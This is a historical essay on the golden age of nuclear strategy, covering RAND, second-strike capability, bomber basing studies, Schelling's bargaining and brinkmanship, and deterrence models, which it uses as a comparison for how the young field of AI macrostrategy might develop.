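# The golden age of nuclear strategy and its later stagnation as a comparison for AI macrostrategy

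## What was the golden age of nuclear strategy, and why compare AI strategy with it?

The golden age of nuclear strategy was the roughly twenty years after 1945 when a small group of civilians, nearly all working in the United States, developed most of the concepts that governments and scholars still use to think about nuclear weapons. *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy* (Freedman and Michaels 2019), the standard history of the field, treats strategy as the relationship between political ends and military means. Nuclear weapons strain that relationship because a state that uses them against a similarly armed opponent may not survive to benefit from winning. By the mid-1960s the group had a theory of how nuclear weapons could prevent wars. After that, equally important new ideas became rarer, though disputes over targeting and arms control continued.

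The study of AI's long-range consequences is a young, small field with little evidence, much as nuclear strategy was in 1950. It would help people in the field to know how long its productive period might last. The central questions are whether nuclear strategy finished its main work in twenty years and whether they should expect the same of AI strategy.

### The strategists and RAND

Bernard Brodie, a political scientist who had written about naval strategy, was the first of the nuclear strategists. Zellen, who wrote a thesis on Brodie's thought, counts him among the first civilian defence intellectuals to enter the military world. In 1946 Brodie wrote that the military had so far existed to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* places this line near the start of a large and mostly deductive literature. According to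 INFORMS, the operations research society, Brodie worked from 1951 to 1966 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California.

Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician, directed RAND's studies of strategic air power and wrote *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), on how hard it is to ensure that a retaliatory force survives a surprise attack. Thomas Schelling, an economist, analysed threats as a kind of bargaining. Herman Kahn, a physicist, became notorious for asking in public how a country might fight and survive a nuclear war. William Kaufmann, a political scientist, attacked the Eisenhower administration's policy of threatening massive retaliation and later drafted speeches for secretaries of defence; according to Li (2016), he called himself a "ghost-writer". Henry Kissinger, also a political scientist, published a book on nuclear weapons and foreign policy in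 1957, long before he held office. Glenn Snyder, another political scientist, distinguished in 1961 between deterring an attack and defending against one.

The early nuclear strategists came from an odd mix of professions. Walt (1991), in *The Renaissance of Security Studies*, also lists sociologists and psychologists among them. He says the mix arose because the problem was new, so older strategic thought was only partly relevant and the field had no established scholars to keep outsiders away.

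RAND began because General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, worried that his wartime scientists would leave for universities and industry as soon as the fighting ended. American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, by the journalist Fred Kaplan, describes a lunch at an airbase near San Francisco on 1 October 1945 at which Arnold pledged $10 million of leftover research money for a group of civilians, housed at the Douglas Aircraft Company, to study intercontinental warfare. RAND's *Our History* dates the resulting Project RAND (for "research and development") to 1946. The project's first report, that May, was a design for a satellite.

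RAND brought in social scientists later, at the urging of mathematicians. In 1947 Olaf Helmer and John Williams of the mathematics division argued that military problems also needed economists and political scientists. Williams was also fond of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and he wanted people who could find out what nations actually value, which the theory needs as input. Many of RAND's engineers thought social science was soft, but Williams got his new divisions, and by that autumn the staff had reached 150. In 1948 RAND left Douglas and became an independent nonprofit, still under Air Force contract. A loan and a loan guarantee from the Ford Foundation gave it a million dollars of operating capital, according to Philanthropy Roundtable.

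A secret study that began in December 1951 gives some idea of how the mixture of disciplines worked. Ernst Plesset, a physicist, had learned that a hydrogen bomb was feasible. He drew circles showing how far its blast, heat and radiation would reach, and gave them to Brodie, the economist Charles Hitch and the missile engineer Jim Lipp, who laid them over maps. By Kaplan's account in American Heritage, they found that 55 twenty-megaton bombs would destroy the fifty largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people within minutes. Hitch and Brodie then tried to design an attack on industry that would spare civilians, but still estimated ten or eleven million deaths. Lipp left the project after three weeks. Brodie concluded that "national objectives cannot be consonant with national suicide", and spent years working out what followed from that. A physicist working alone would probably have calculated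 the bomb's effects without going on to study what they meant for strategy.

### Deterrence with two countries

The vocabulary of the field is easier to learn from an example than from definitions. Take two hostile countries, A and B. B would gain something worth G by attacking A. B also believes that A would retaliate with probability p and do damage D. Deterrence means preventing an action by making its expected cost exceed its expected gain, so A deters B when

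p × D > G

If D is a thousand times larger than G, B should hold back even when it thinks the chance of retaliation is only one in five hundred. This is why nuclear threats can work even though carrying them out would be mad. But p is B's estimate, so A can influence it only indirectly.

Suppose A keeps a hundred bombers on ten airfields. B can destroy them all with ten well-placed bombs if the bombs arrive without warning. Such an attack, meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they can take off or launch, is called a first strike. It would leave A with nothing to retaliate with, so D is zero and the bombers do not deter B. Suppose instead that A has twenty missiles on submarines that B cannot find. A can then destroy twenty cities whatever B does first. With far fewer weapons, A now has a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a first strike and still retaliate with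 unacceptable damage.

A must also decide where to aim. Countervalue targeting means aiming at cities and industry, and it is cheap because cities are large and don't move. Counterforce targeting means aiming at the opponent's military forces, especially its nuclear forces. Suppose B has a hundred missiles in underground silos, and each of A's warheads has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If A fires one warhead at each silo, about twenty missiles survive. If it fires two at each, about four survive, which could still destroy four cities. If B adds fifty more silos, A needs a hundred more warheads to keep aiming two at each. The purpose of counterforce targeting is damage limitation, which means reducing the harm A would suffer in a nuclear war.

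Counterforce also depends on timing, because if B has already fired, A's warheads hit empty silos. The historian Francis Gavin, in *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), quotes the analyst Earl Ravenal's 1982 conclusion that counterforce and a first strike therefore imply each other. The argument is strong but not conclusive, since B might hold some missiles in reserve. Still, it explains why B will see a large counterforce arsenal as preparation for an attack. Counterforce tends to weaken strategic stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons.

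The main reason to want counterforce is to protect allies. Suppose A has an ally, C, which borders B and has no nuclear weapons. A promises to use its own if B invades C. This is called extended deterrence, and it is much harder than protecting oneself, because B can reasonably doubt that A would sacrifice its own cities for C's. If A could destroy most of B's missiles, it would lose less by keeping its promise, and B would find the promise easier to believe. But the same capability gives B a reason to shoot first in a crisis. Gavin cites two RAND analysts, Glenn Kent and David Thaler, who called the best available compromise "optimum instability", meaning enough counterforce to make the Soviet Union afraid of starting a crisis, but not so much that a crisis would run out of control.

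The United States was in A's position, with West Berlin, a hundred miles inside hostile territory, as the extreme case of C. Its choice of targets changed accordingly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 18 percent of the weapons in the war plan of autumn 1962 were aimed at cities and industry. A little over a year later, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, turned towards assured destruction, his standard that American forces must be able to destroy a set share of Soviet society after absorbing an attack. The number of weapons needed depended on their purpose, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Debate* noted in 1966. It said a minimum force aimed at cities might be enough if the only purpose was to deter a nuclear attack on the United States, but protecting other interests or limiting damage required larger and more sophisticated forces.

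### When the golden age began

Historians disagree about when the golden age began but largely agree about when it ended. Walt dates it from 1955 to 1965. Trachtenberg (1989) titles his paper *Strategic Thought in America, 1952-1966*. In 1952, the United States tested the first hydrogen bomb, and Plesset's team briefed officials in Washington on the weapon.

Baldwin (1995), in *Security Studies and the End of the Cold War*, objects to the label "golden age". He argues that the "most creative and exciting period" in the study of security was the decade before, 1945 to 1955, when scholars asked what security is, how much prosperity or civil liberty is worth giving up for it, and how far a country can get by non-military means. After 1955, he argues, scholars turned to the narrower question of how to use a particular set of weapons. He grants that deterrence theory was among the most impressive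 achievements in the study of international relations, but he complains that scholars later forgot the earlier questions had ever been part of their field.

The start date depends on whether one is tracing deterrence theory, which began in the 1950s, or thought about national security, which began earlier. This report uses 1945 to 1965, which includes Brodie's first writings. Freedman and Michaels give a good reason to start that early. In their account, debates still center on the issues of targeting, survival, deterrence and control that people framed early in the nuclear age. The choice matters for the comparison with AI because the main work took twenty years if counted from 1945 but only ten if counted from 1955, and the shorter count leaves out a decade of preparation. If Baldwin is right, the work also looks complete partly because the field narrowed its questions until it could answer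 them.

### The comparison with AI

AI macrostrategy is research on the large questions about how to handle advanced AI, such as who should build it, how fast and under what agreements. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, an online forum post, defines the field more narrowly, as the study of how to prioritise resources to get good outcomes from AI. *Forethought*, the announcement of a research group of that name, applies the term to work on the transition to a world with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Macrostrategy research*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, says there is no agreed term for this research and estimates that probably only dozens of people work on it full-time.

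Some writers on AI and national security draw the nuclear parallel themselves. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states once developed nuclear strategies to survive and now need a strategy for superintelligence, with a form of deterrence at its core. RAND is also an institutional link between the two fields. Its collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), commissioned jointly with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, examines, among other things, whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would upset the nuclear balance. In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster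 on the way to AGI, whichever course the technology takes.

None of this, including RAND's interest in AI, shows that the two fields will develop alike. The better reason to compare them is that their methods are similar. Walt points out that nuclear strategists had no record of nuclear war to learn from apart from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that much of the relevant information was secret, so they relied on deduction, supplemented by analogies and anecdotes. According to 80,000 Hours, AI macrostrategists have much the same problem, because the systems and political dynamics they theorise about mostly do not exist yet, which makes their conclusions hard to check. If such fields tend to quickly exhaust the ideas they can reach by deduction and then stall for lack of data, one would expect to see this in the history of nuclear strategy.

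### Three tests of a plateau

A plateau here means a period in which a field adds few new core concepts. People who call nuclear strategy finished sometimes mean this, but they may also mean that experts came to agree or that governments adopted the theory. These claims need separate tests.

The concept test is whether new core concepts have stopped appearing. A core concept is one that later analysts need in order to state their problem. Second-strike capability is a core concept, but a calculation of how many submarines provide it is not. The line is blurry, and much of the disagreement about plateaus is about where to draw it. Walt judged that by the mid-1960s the central questions of deterrence theory were "well understood if not yet fully resolved". *Casting the atomic canon* (Egeland, Fraise and Taha, 2021) quotes Freedman writing in 1989 of "the intellectual exhaustion of nuclear strategy",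 but adds that scholars now talk of a revival, so a verdict under this test can go out of date. A lack of new concepts doesn't prove that none are left to find, because people may have stopped looking. Walt also blames the decline on a shortage of doctoral students and on the Vietnam War, which made the subject unfashionable.

Nuclear strategy did worse on the agreement test, which is whether experts give the same answers, even at the end of its best period. In May 1966 the U.S. Naval Institute contrasted C. P. Snow, the British novelist and physicist, who thought general nuclear war was a mathematical certainty without nuclear disarmament, with Kahn and Schelling, who were less fatalistic. Half a century later, Freedman and Michaels still find "no definitive answers" to the main questions and describe the debates as cyclical, although knowledge has accumulated. Shared concepts let the strategists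 disagree more precisely. Any apparent agreement also depends on which experts are polled. Warnings that threats could feed a spiral of conflict came mainly from academic peace researchers, Walt notes, and they were a separate community from the civilian strategists.

The policy test is whether governments do what the theory recommends. Speeches are poor evidence of this. Gavin distinguishes four histories of American nuclear weapons: what strategists thought, what officials declared, what the armed forces built and targeted, and what presidents privately intended. These often differ. Richard Nixon hated the idea of mutual assured destruction, in which each side's safety rests on its ability to destroy the other, but he signed treaties based on it. Gavin mainly criticises the "nuclear revolution" school, which later refined Brodie's and Schelling's ideas and holds that a modest force able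 to survive attack is enough for security. On that theory, the United States should have kept a small arsenal, given up on missile defence and worried little about new nuclear states, but it did none of these things.

Washington's purchase of counterforce weapons does not show that it ignored the strategists. Kaufmann had pressed for counterforce himself, and McNamara hired many civilians from RAND, so the government was following some of the golden age's thinkers against others. Policy cannot follow all theorists when they disagree, so failing the agreement test makes the policy test hard to score. If American leaders disregarded a correct theory, the intellectual work could still have been complete. But on Gavin's reading, they wanted things from nuclear weapons that the theory had no good account of, chiefly to protect distant allies while keeping them from building their own bombs. If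 he is right, the gap between theory and policy is also a sign that the theorists had not finished their work.

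## How did strategists learn that a deterrent must survive a first strike?

Strategists developed the idea of second-strike capability between roughly 1946 and 1959, and much of the work was about aircraft range, fuel and runways.

### Cities or forces

Brodie came close to seeing that a deterrent must survive a first strike as early as 1946. In *The Absolute Weapon*, a book of essays he edited that year, he wrote that the first step in American security was to make sure the country could retaliate in kind. He also argued that if 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy a country's economy, a side with 6,000 would gain little from its lead over a side with 2,000.

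But Brodie expected the bombs to fall on cities. He called the city the "made-to-order target", as Zarate and Sokolski (2009) point out in *Nuclear Heuristics*, a collection of Wohlstetter's writings. He concluded that armed forces could fight back after an attack if they did not depend on cities for supplies, which made retaliation mostly a supply problem.

William Borden, a former bomber pilot, took the opposite view the same year in *There Will Be No Time*. He expected a war of rockets with atomic warheads, and thought a country that wanted to win would fire them first at the other side's means of retaliation, because destroying its cities would not stop it from shooting back. If Borden was right, Brodie's point about numbers fails, because the extra 4,000 bombs could destroy the other side's 2,000 before they were used.

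Borden's targets and Brodie's purpose together make up most of the idea of a second strike, but neither man had the figures to show how exposed a real force was. In "Strategy as a Science" (1949), Brodie complained that officers still relied on the "principles of war", a short list of maxims too general to help anyone choose between two weapons. He wanted a method more like economics, because strategy is partly a matter of using limited resources well. A strategist should be able to say what another dollar buys when spent on one weapon rather than another, but the article did not supply a method for working this out.

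### The bomber bases

In May 1951 Charles Hitch, by then head of RAND's economics division, passed Wohlstetter a question from the Air Force about how the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, should base itself overseas. By Zarate and Sokolski's account, Wohlstetter first took this for routine logistics but changed his mind over a weekend. A lot of money was at stake, since Congress had appropriated $3.5 billion for bases at home and abroad for fiscal 1952 alone.

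The main bomber, the B-47, could fly 1,750 nautical miles to a target and back. The nearest bases in the United States were 3,300 miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. The Air Force therefore planned to keep most of its roughly 1,600 B-47s at home in peacetime and to move nearly all of them overseas once war began.

Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, usually known as R-266, changed the question to how the United States could destroy a set of Soviet industrial targets while Soviet bombers were attacking its bases. They used systems analysis, which compares whole combinations of weapons, bases and tactics by what each would cost to do the same job. Four distances mattered: from the base to its targets, to good entry points through Soviet air defences, to supplies in the United States, and to the bases from which Soviet bombers would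 come. A base close to its targets is also close to the enemy. A third of the planned overseas operating bases lay within reach of Soviet light bombers, and about five-sixths of the overseas bases were within a hundred miles of the sea, where radar cover was poor.

The team compared four systems. The bombers could operate from overseas bases near the Soviet Union, with better defences than the Air Force had planned, or from overseas bases farther away. They could also stay in the United States and refuel either from tankers in the air or by landing briefly overseas.

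Tankers were very expensive because each extra one added less range than the one before. Using them to stretch a B-47's radius to 3,600 miles tripled the cost of the system, and stretching it to 5,200 miles multiplied the cost by ten. A ground refuelling base added only about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing. A bomber would spend only two or three hours at a refuelling base near enemy territory, so an attacker would probably find the field empty.

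Wohlstetter and colleagues put the three-year cost of each main system, in billions of dollars beyond what the Air Force already owned, as follows.

| System | Weak Soviet attack | Moderate attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bases, refuelling on the ground overseas | 18.3 | 22.3 | 30.2 |
| US bases, refuelling in the air | 36.0 | 41.8 | 59.6 |
| Operating bases overseas, near the Soviet Union | 28.4 | 42.5 | 59.8 |

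The weak attack used 30 atomic bombs against SAC and the strong one used 240. Most of the rise in the bottom row comes from replacing bombers destroyed on the ground, which took 580 spare aircraft in the weak case and 3,020 in the strong one. Overseas bases farther back did even worse against a moderate attack, costing $50.2 billion in their better version, because they needed more tankers and were still too far forward for the bombers to escape in time.

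The differences grew when the team compared the forces on a fixed budget instead of a fixed task. With $40 billion and a moderate Soviet attack, the ground-refuelled force destroyed 501 targets, the overseas force 165 and the air-refuelled force 88. If Soviet forces were stronger than the planners expected, those numbers fell to 265, 67 and 13.

Home bases were not safe either. The team estimated that a mass raid with 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers in the United States if warning was inadequate, but less than 20 percent if the bombers had time to leave. It therefore recommended that SAC operate from the United States, well inside the radar network, and be ready to evacuate on warning. SAC should use overseas bases only for refuelling, have more of them than traffic required, and bury or spread out their fuel stores. All the protective work would cost about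 $10 million a base.

The Air Force accepted the study's main conclusion, but accounts differ on when. Zarate's introduction to *Nuclear Heuristics* says late 1953, while an essay in the same book by Henry Rowen, one of the study's four authors, says the end of 1955. Both men admired Wohlstetter, and R-266 itself says that the Air Force was already moving towards the preferred system, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the study.

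### From striking power to deterrence

R-266 measured targets destroyed per dollar. The study did not begin with the question of what would stop Soviet leaders from attacking, and by Zarate and Sokolski's account its bearing on deterrence became clear only as the work went on. The R-266 team took up deterrence directly in RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956). The report argued that matching the Soviet Union plane for plane was irrelevant to deterrence, since one atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy a great many modern jets on the ground. A large unprotected force would invite attack, because the Soviet Union could win, but only by striking first. The report proposed some fifty protective measures, costing about 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. Zarate and Sokolski credit the team with coining the terms "first strike"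 and "second strike".

This history only partly fits Walt's picture of a field that relied on deduction. The team had no data on nuclear war, but its ample data on aircraft ranges, construction costs, radar coverage and blast damage were enough to undermine a plan costing billions. Borden had reached the central insight eight years earlier by reasoning alone, but his work had much less effect.

The specific advice soon became outdated. By February 1954, two months before the final version of R-266 came out, *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman 1954) had concluded that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be entirely ineffective against a missile that arrived without warning. Such a missile might leave no time to evacuate. The force still had to survive a first strike, so engineers needed another way to protect it. The next answer was to put missiles in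 underground silos. Zarate and Sokolski report that engineers had thought structures could withstand a blast pressure of at most 30 or 40 pounds per square inch, until Paul Weidlinger, working with Wohlstetter's team, designed a silo to withstand 200.

### The six hurdles

Wohlstetter made the argument publicly in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", written in 1958 and published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. The paper attacked the common belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs automatically deter each other. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten obsolete bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter even an opponent with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. He estimated that even if the bombers were dispersed among ten very strong shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving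 the attack aimed at it.

He argued that a retaliatory force has to clear six hurdles in succession. First, it must operate safely and affordably throughout peacetime, which counts against schemes that scatter weapons so widely that accidents become likely. Then it must survive the attack. Spreading bombers over more bases helps only up to a point, because a $16 million missile could destroy a squadron costing $500 million over five years. (How accurate such missiles must be to destroy a silo was long disputed.) Next, someone must decide to retaliate and get the order through. Missile submarines survive well but have trouble at this stage, because an attacker can jam long-distance radio or destroy the command centres.

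The weapons must then have enough fuel to reach enemy territory, which was still a serious problem for most American bombers, and get past fighters and defensive missiles. Small missiles are easy to hide but carry fewer decoys to confuse those defenses. Finally, the weapons must destroy their targets despite shelters. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000, but that good shelters would raise the number of weapons needed to about sixty.

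In a made-up example, Force X has 1,000 bombers crowded onto a few airfields, and Force Y has 200 well-hidden missiles. Each figure below is the share of weapons that clear a hurdle, out of those that cleared the one before. The product of these shares matters more than the order of the hurdles.

| Hurdle | Force X | Force Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ready on an ordinary day | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Survives the first strike | 0.05 | 0.80 |
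| Receives the order | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Reaches enemy territory | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Gets past the defences | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Destroys its target | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Share that clears all six | 0.0115 | 0.179 |
| Targets destroyed, on average | about 12 | about 36 |

If nobody attacked these forces first, the survival figure would be 1 for both, and X would destroy about 230 targets to Y's 45. After a first strike, X does a third as much damage as Y, even though a peacetime count of weapons would rate it five times stronger. Doubling X to 2,000 bombers on the same airfields raises the number of targets it can destroy after a first strike to only about 23. Protecting the original 1,000 so that a fifth survive, instead of a twentieth, raises that number to 46.

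The calculation probably overstates X's strength. Only about 26 of its bombers would reach the enemy's defences, compared with 512 if no attack had come first, and defenders facing so few aircraft could probably shoot down more than half. The average for Y can also be misleading. If its missiles all depend on one command centre, there is a 70 percent chance that they receive the order and destroy about 51 targets, and a 30 percent chance that they destroy none.

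### How much risk would an attacker accept?

Attacking even a highly vulnerable nuclear force carries some risk of disaster for the attacker, and many critics thought this risk was enough to deter an attack. P. M. S. Blackett, a British physicist and Nobel laureate whom Wohlstetter had criticised by name, wrote in 1962 that Wohlstetter seemed not to have thought deeply about the consequences of nuclear war, or to have imagined himself giving the order to attack that he considered sane for Soviet leaders to give.

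Wohlstetter's answer was that leaders compare risks, and that doing nothing can be risky too. A Soviet government that expected an American attack, or was about to lose its satellite states to revolt, might see a surprise attack as the smaller danger. The simple condition for deterrence, p × D > G, leaves this out, because it treats staying at peace as free. If staying at peace carries an expected loss of W, the condition becomes

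p × D > G + W

A force that deters comfortably in a quiet year may fail in a crisis, when W is large, without losing a single weapon. (Schelling would make much of the case where each side's W is its fear of the other's first strike.)

Wohlstetter's favourite precedent was Pearl Harbor, which his wife, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, was studying at RAND. The 1956 report cites her finding that American army staff, meeting less than two weeks before the attack, thought the risks were too great for Japan. Japanese planners put their chances at about even or slightly worse, and went ahead. The precedent shows that governments do take such gambles. But Japan was not risking the loss of its cities within hours, so Blackett's objection still has some force.

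### Did the strategists exaggerate the Soviet threat?

American officials overstated Soviet strength in the years that followed. Arms Control Wonk (2012) recounts that in 1956 General Curtis LeMay, the commander of Strategic Air Command, told Congress that the Soviet Union would be stronger than the United States from 1958 on. Some of the alarm came from an air display at which the same Soviet bombers flew past twice. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, the estimates of Soviet bomber strength proved exaggerated. The Cato Institute (2013) argues that the later public case for keeping bombers, land-based missiles and submarines also overstated the Soviet ability to destroy them.

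This is less clearly a problem for R-266. Wohlstetter and colleagues admitted that they had "no reliable knowledge" of what Soviet capabilities would be in 1956, so they tested a range. Even against 30 bombs, their preferred system was the cheapest by about $10 billion. They conceded that overseas bases would look better if Soviet atomic forces turned out much smaller than expected.

Another criticism comes from The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), which argues that American planners worried about long-range attack while Soviet strategists at first concentrated on their own neighbourhood. This weakens the case for fearing a raid on Nebraska, but it does little to support the plan that R-266 rejected, because the overseas bases were in or near that neighbourhood.

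In "The Delicate Balance of Terror", Wohlstetter warned that at critical moments in the 1960s the United States might not have the power to deter an attack. He was right about what a deterrent force needs, but the Soviet missile force that was supposed to make the problem urgent arrived years later than he expected. In September 1961 a US National Intelligence Estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for missiles that could reach the United States at only 10 to 25.

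## How did threats, risk and bargaining become a theory?

A force that can survive a first strike lets a country retaliate, but it doesn't make the country's threats believable, least of all threats on behalf of allies. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, sees much of deterrence theory as an effort to solve this credibility problem.

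The best-known solution came from Schelling, who had published on bargaining before he worked on nuclear weapons. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) complained that deterrence had no literature comparable to those on inflation, Asian flu or smog. He proposed to treat most conflicts as bargaining, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and both sides can lose if they fail to agree.

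### Commitment

Schelling's basic example is the sale of a house. A buyer thinks the house is worth $20,000 but wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so is useless, because any buyer would say it. But he could make an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he wouldn't pay it. If the seller knows about the bet and would rather have $16,000 than no sale, he will accept $16,000.

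The buyer has gained by giving up some of his freedom. In Schelling's words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The tactic can fail if the seller pays the third party to cancel the bet. If the seller has made a similar bet against accepting less than $19,000, there is no sale. In a nuclear crisis, two incompatible commitments could mean war.

American troops in Europe were a commitment of this kind. Schelling wrote that their acknowledged purpose was to convince the Soviet Union that a war in Europe would involve the United States whether it liked it or not. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* (1966), reprinted in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*, he suggested very tentatively that threats to defend the homeland are credible without any effort, while a country has to make its threats to defend anything abroad credible.

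In a lecture of March 1959, published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, listed four ways to make a threat credible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably to carry it out, or put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down. He can also leave the victim unsure what the threatener's rational choice would be. Finally, he can appear irrational or, like Hitler, actually be irrational.

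### The threat that leaves something to chance

Few governments would commit themselves to a war that was certain to destroy them for the sake of an ally. Schelling's answer was to make the threat smaller by creating a small chance of all-out nuclear war, rather than threatening to start one. If we are in a boat together and I threaten to tip it over, you won't believe me. But if I start rocking it, you may well do what I want, because it could tip over even though neither of us wants it to.

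In its pure form, the threat is a roulette wheel in a box, with a known chance each day of starting a total war. The threatener switches it on and cannot switch it off until the opponent complies. He never has to decide to start a war, so the threat doesn't depend on the opponent believing that he would. At 1 percent a week, the total risk after ten weeks is about 10 percent.

Schelling thought that real crises contained something like this box. A government in a crisis has to act on ambiguous warnings. It delegates some decisions, and others depend on who happens to be in the room. It therefore can't be sure what it will do, and its opponent knows this. Schelling called the deliberate use of this risk brinkmanship. He pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery, rather than a cliff edge where one can stand safely and decide whether to jump.

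On this view, even an army too weak to win a limited war could deter one, since any fighting between the superpowers might escalate out of control. Schelling thought the 1958 landing of American troops in Lebanon had succeeded because it was risky.

Using risk as a threat is harder than describing it, because the threatener runs the same risk as the target. The risk must be large enough to frighten the target but small enough for the threatener to bear. Governments cannot set it precisely, and Dixit, McAdams and Skeath argue in *'We Haven't Got But One More Day'* (2019) that both sides lost control of it in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

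### How much risk will the other side accept?

Ellsberg's lecture gave the target of a threat two choices, to resist or to comply. Suppose defiance is worth w to the target if the threatener does nothing and d if the threatener carries out the threat, while compliance is worth c. If the target thinks the chance of punishment is p, defiance is worth (1 − p) × w + p × d on average. This is less than c, so that the target should comply, when

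p > (w − c) / (w − d)

Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. The numerator is what the target gives up by complying. The denominator is the difference between the target's payoff if it defies the threat and goes unpunished and its payoff if it defies the threat and is punished. The values below are invented.

| Threat | w | c | d | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small demand, moderate punishment | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20% |
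| Large demand, moderate punishment | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70% |
| Small demand, nuclear punishment | 100 | 80 | −900 | 2% |
| Large demand, nuclear punishment | 100 | 30 | −900 | 7% |
| Demand as bad as the nuclear punishment | 100 | −900 | −900 | 100% |

Even under a nuclear threat, raising the demand from small to large more than triples the risk that the target will accept, and no threat works if complying is as bad as the punishment. (The earlier condition for deterrence, p × D > G, is a special case. If holding back is worth 0, a successful attack is worth G and retaliation costs D, the critical risk is G/D.)

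The threatener has a critical risk too. Suppose country A gets 100 if B gives in, 60 if A drops its demand and −900 if there is a war. A will accept a risk of war of up to 4 percent, so it can outlast a B that will accept only 2 percent, but not one that will accept 7. The size of A's arsenal matters here only through how bad war would be for B, and once war means losing most of B's cities, more warheads hardly make it worse. What A and B have at stake matters more, so one side can still have a bargaining advantage when both arsenals are secure.

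Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it will run to prevail. He adds that leaders need not be reckless to engage in brinkmanship, because a government may hate raising the risk but hate backing down more. If everyone knew whose resolve was greater, the less resolved side would give way at once, so these crises happen only when states are unsure.

### Denial and punishment

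An attacker might also hold back because it expects to lose. Snyder drew this distinction in a 1959 monograph, which Schelling cites, and developed it in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by punishment raises the cost that an attacker expects. Deterrence by denial lowers its chance of getting what it wants, usually by means of troops, ships and aircraft on the spot. If s is the attacker's chance of success, the condition for deterrence becomes

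p × D > s × G

Suppose an attacker values a piece of territory at 10, would lose 500 from nuclear retaliation, and puts the chance of retaliation at 1 percent. Its expected loss from retaliation is 5. If the invasion has a 90 percent chance of success, the expected gain is 9 and the attacker invades. If the defender sends enough troops to reduce that chance to 40 percent, the expected gain falls to 4 and the attacker does not invade, even though the nuclear threat is no more credible than before.

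Denial has another advantage: troops are still useful if deterrence fails, while retaliation only adds to the destruction. But troops are expensive, and they can weaken the threat of punishment. Schelling noted that a country able to fight a limited war has a less terrible option than retaliation, so its opponent has less reason to believe it would retaliate. Snyder's two kinds of deterrence therefore partly compete, and NATO later spent years arguing over how much to rely on each.

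### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The R-266 team's later report, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back* (1956), had recommended getting American bombers into the air within minutes of an alarm. By late 1957 the Air Force had up to a third of them on fifteen-minute alert. Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science, explains in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019) that this made the bombers harder to destroy on the ground but created a new danger, because a force that reacts within minutes will react to false alarms. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, imagined both sides launching bombers by mistake and the two fleets meeting over the Arctic, where each would take the other as proof of an attack.

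That spring Schelling wrote *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling 1958), later a chapter of his book. It begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asked whether two rational players could frighten each other into war in this way.

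He started with a simple game. Peace is worth 1 to each side. A side that attacks alone gets 0.5, its victim gets −0.5, and both get 0 if they attack together. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness or accident, and both know what that chance is.

If the chance is 20 percent on each side, a side whose opponent means to hold back gets 0.64 from restraint and 0.40 from attacking, so both hold back. If the chance is 80 percent, it gets 0.04 from restraint and 0.10 from attacking, so both attack and get nothing. The threshold is 50 percent. Even if only one side is above it, the other will strike in self-defence, and the first, expecting this, will strike too.

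A 50 percent chance of an irrational attack is far more than anyone would attribute to a functioning government. But the threshold falls as the gain from surprise rises. If attacking alone were worth 0.95 and being attacked −0.95, a 5 percent chance would be enough to make both sides attack, even though both would still prefer peace to a successful surprise attack.

The game did not produce the gradual build-up of fear that Schelling was looking for. Either the original danger was enough to make someone strike, or it wasn't, and further rounds of "he thinks I think" made no difference. To get a spiral, he had to add warning systems to the model. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms, so the government using it is more likely to attack by mistake. When government B seems more dangerous, government A makes its system more sensitive. This makes A more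 dangerous, and B responds in the same way.

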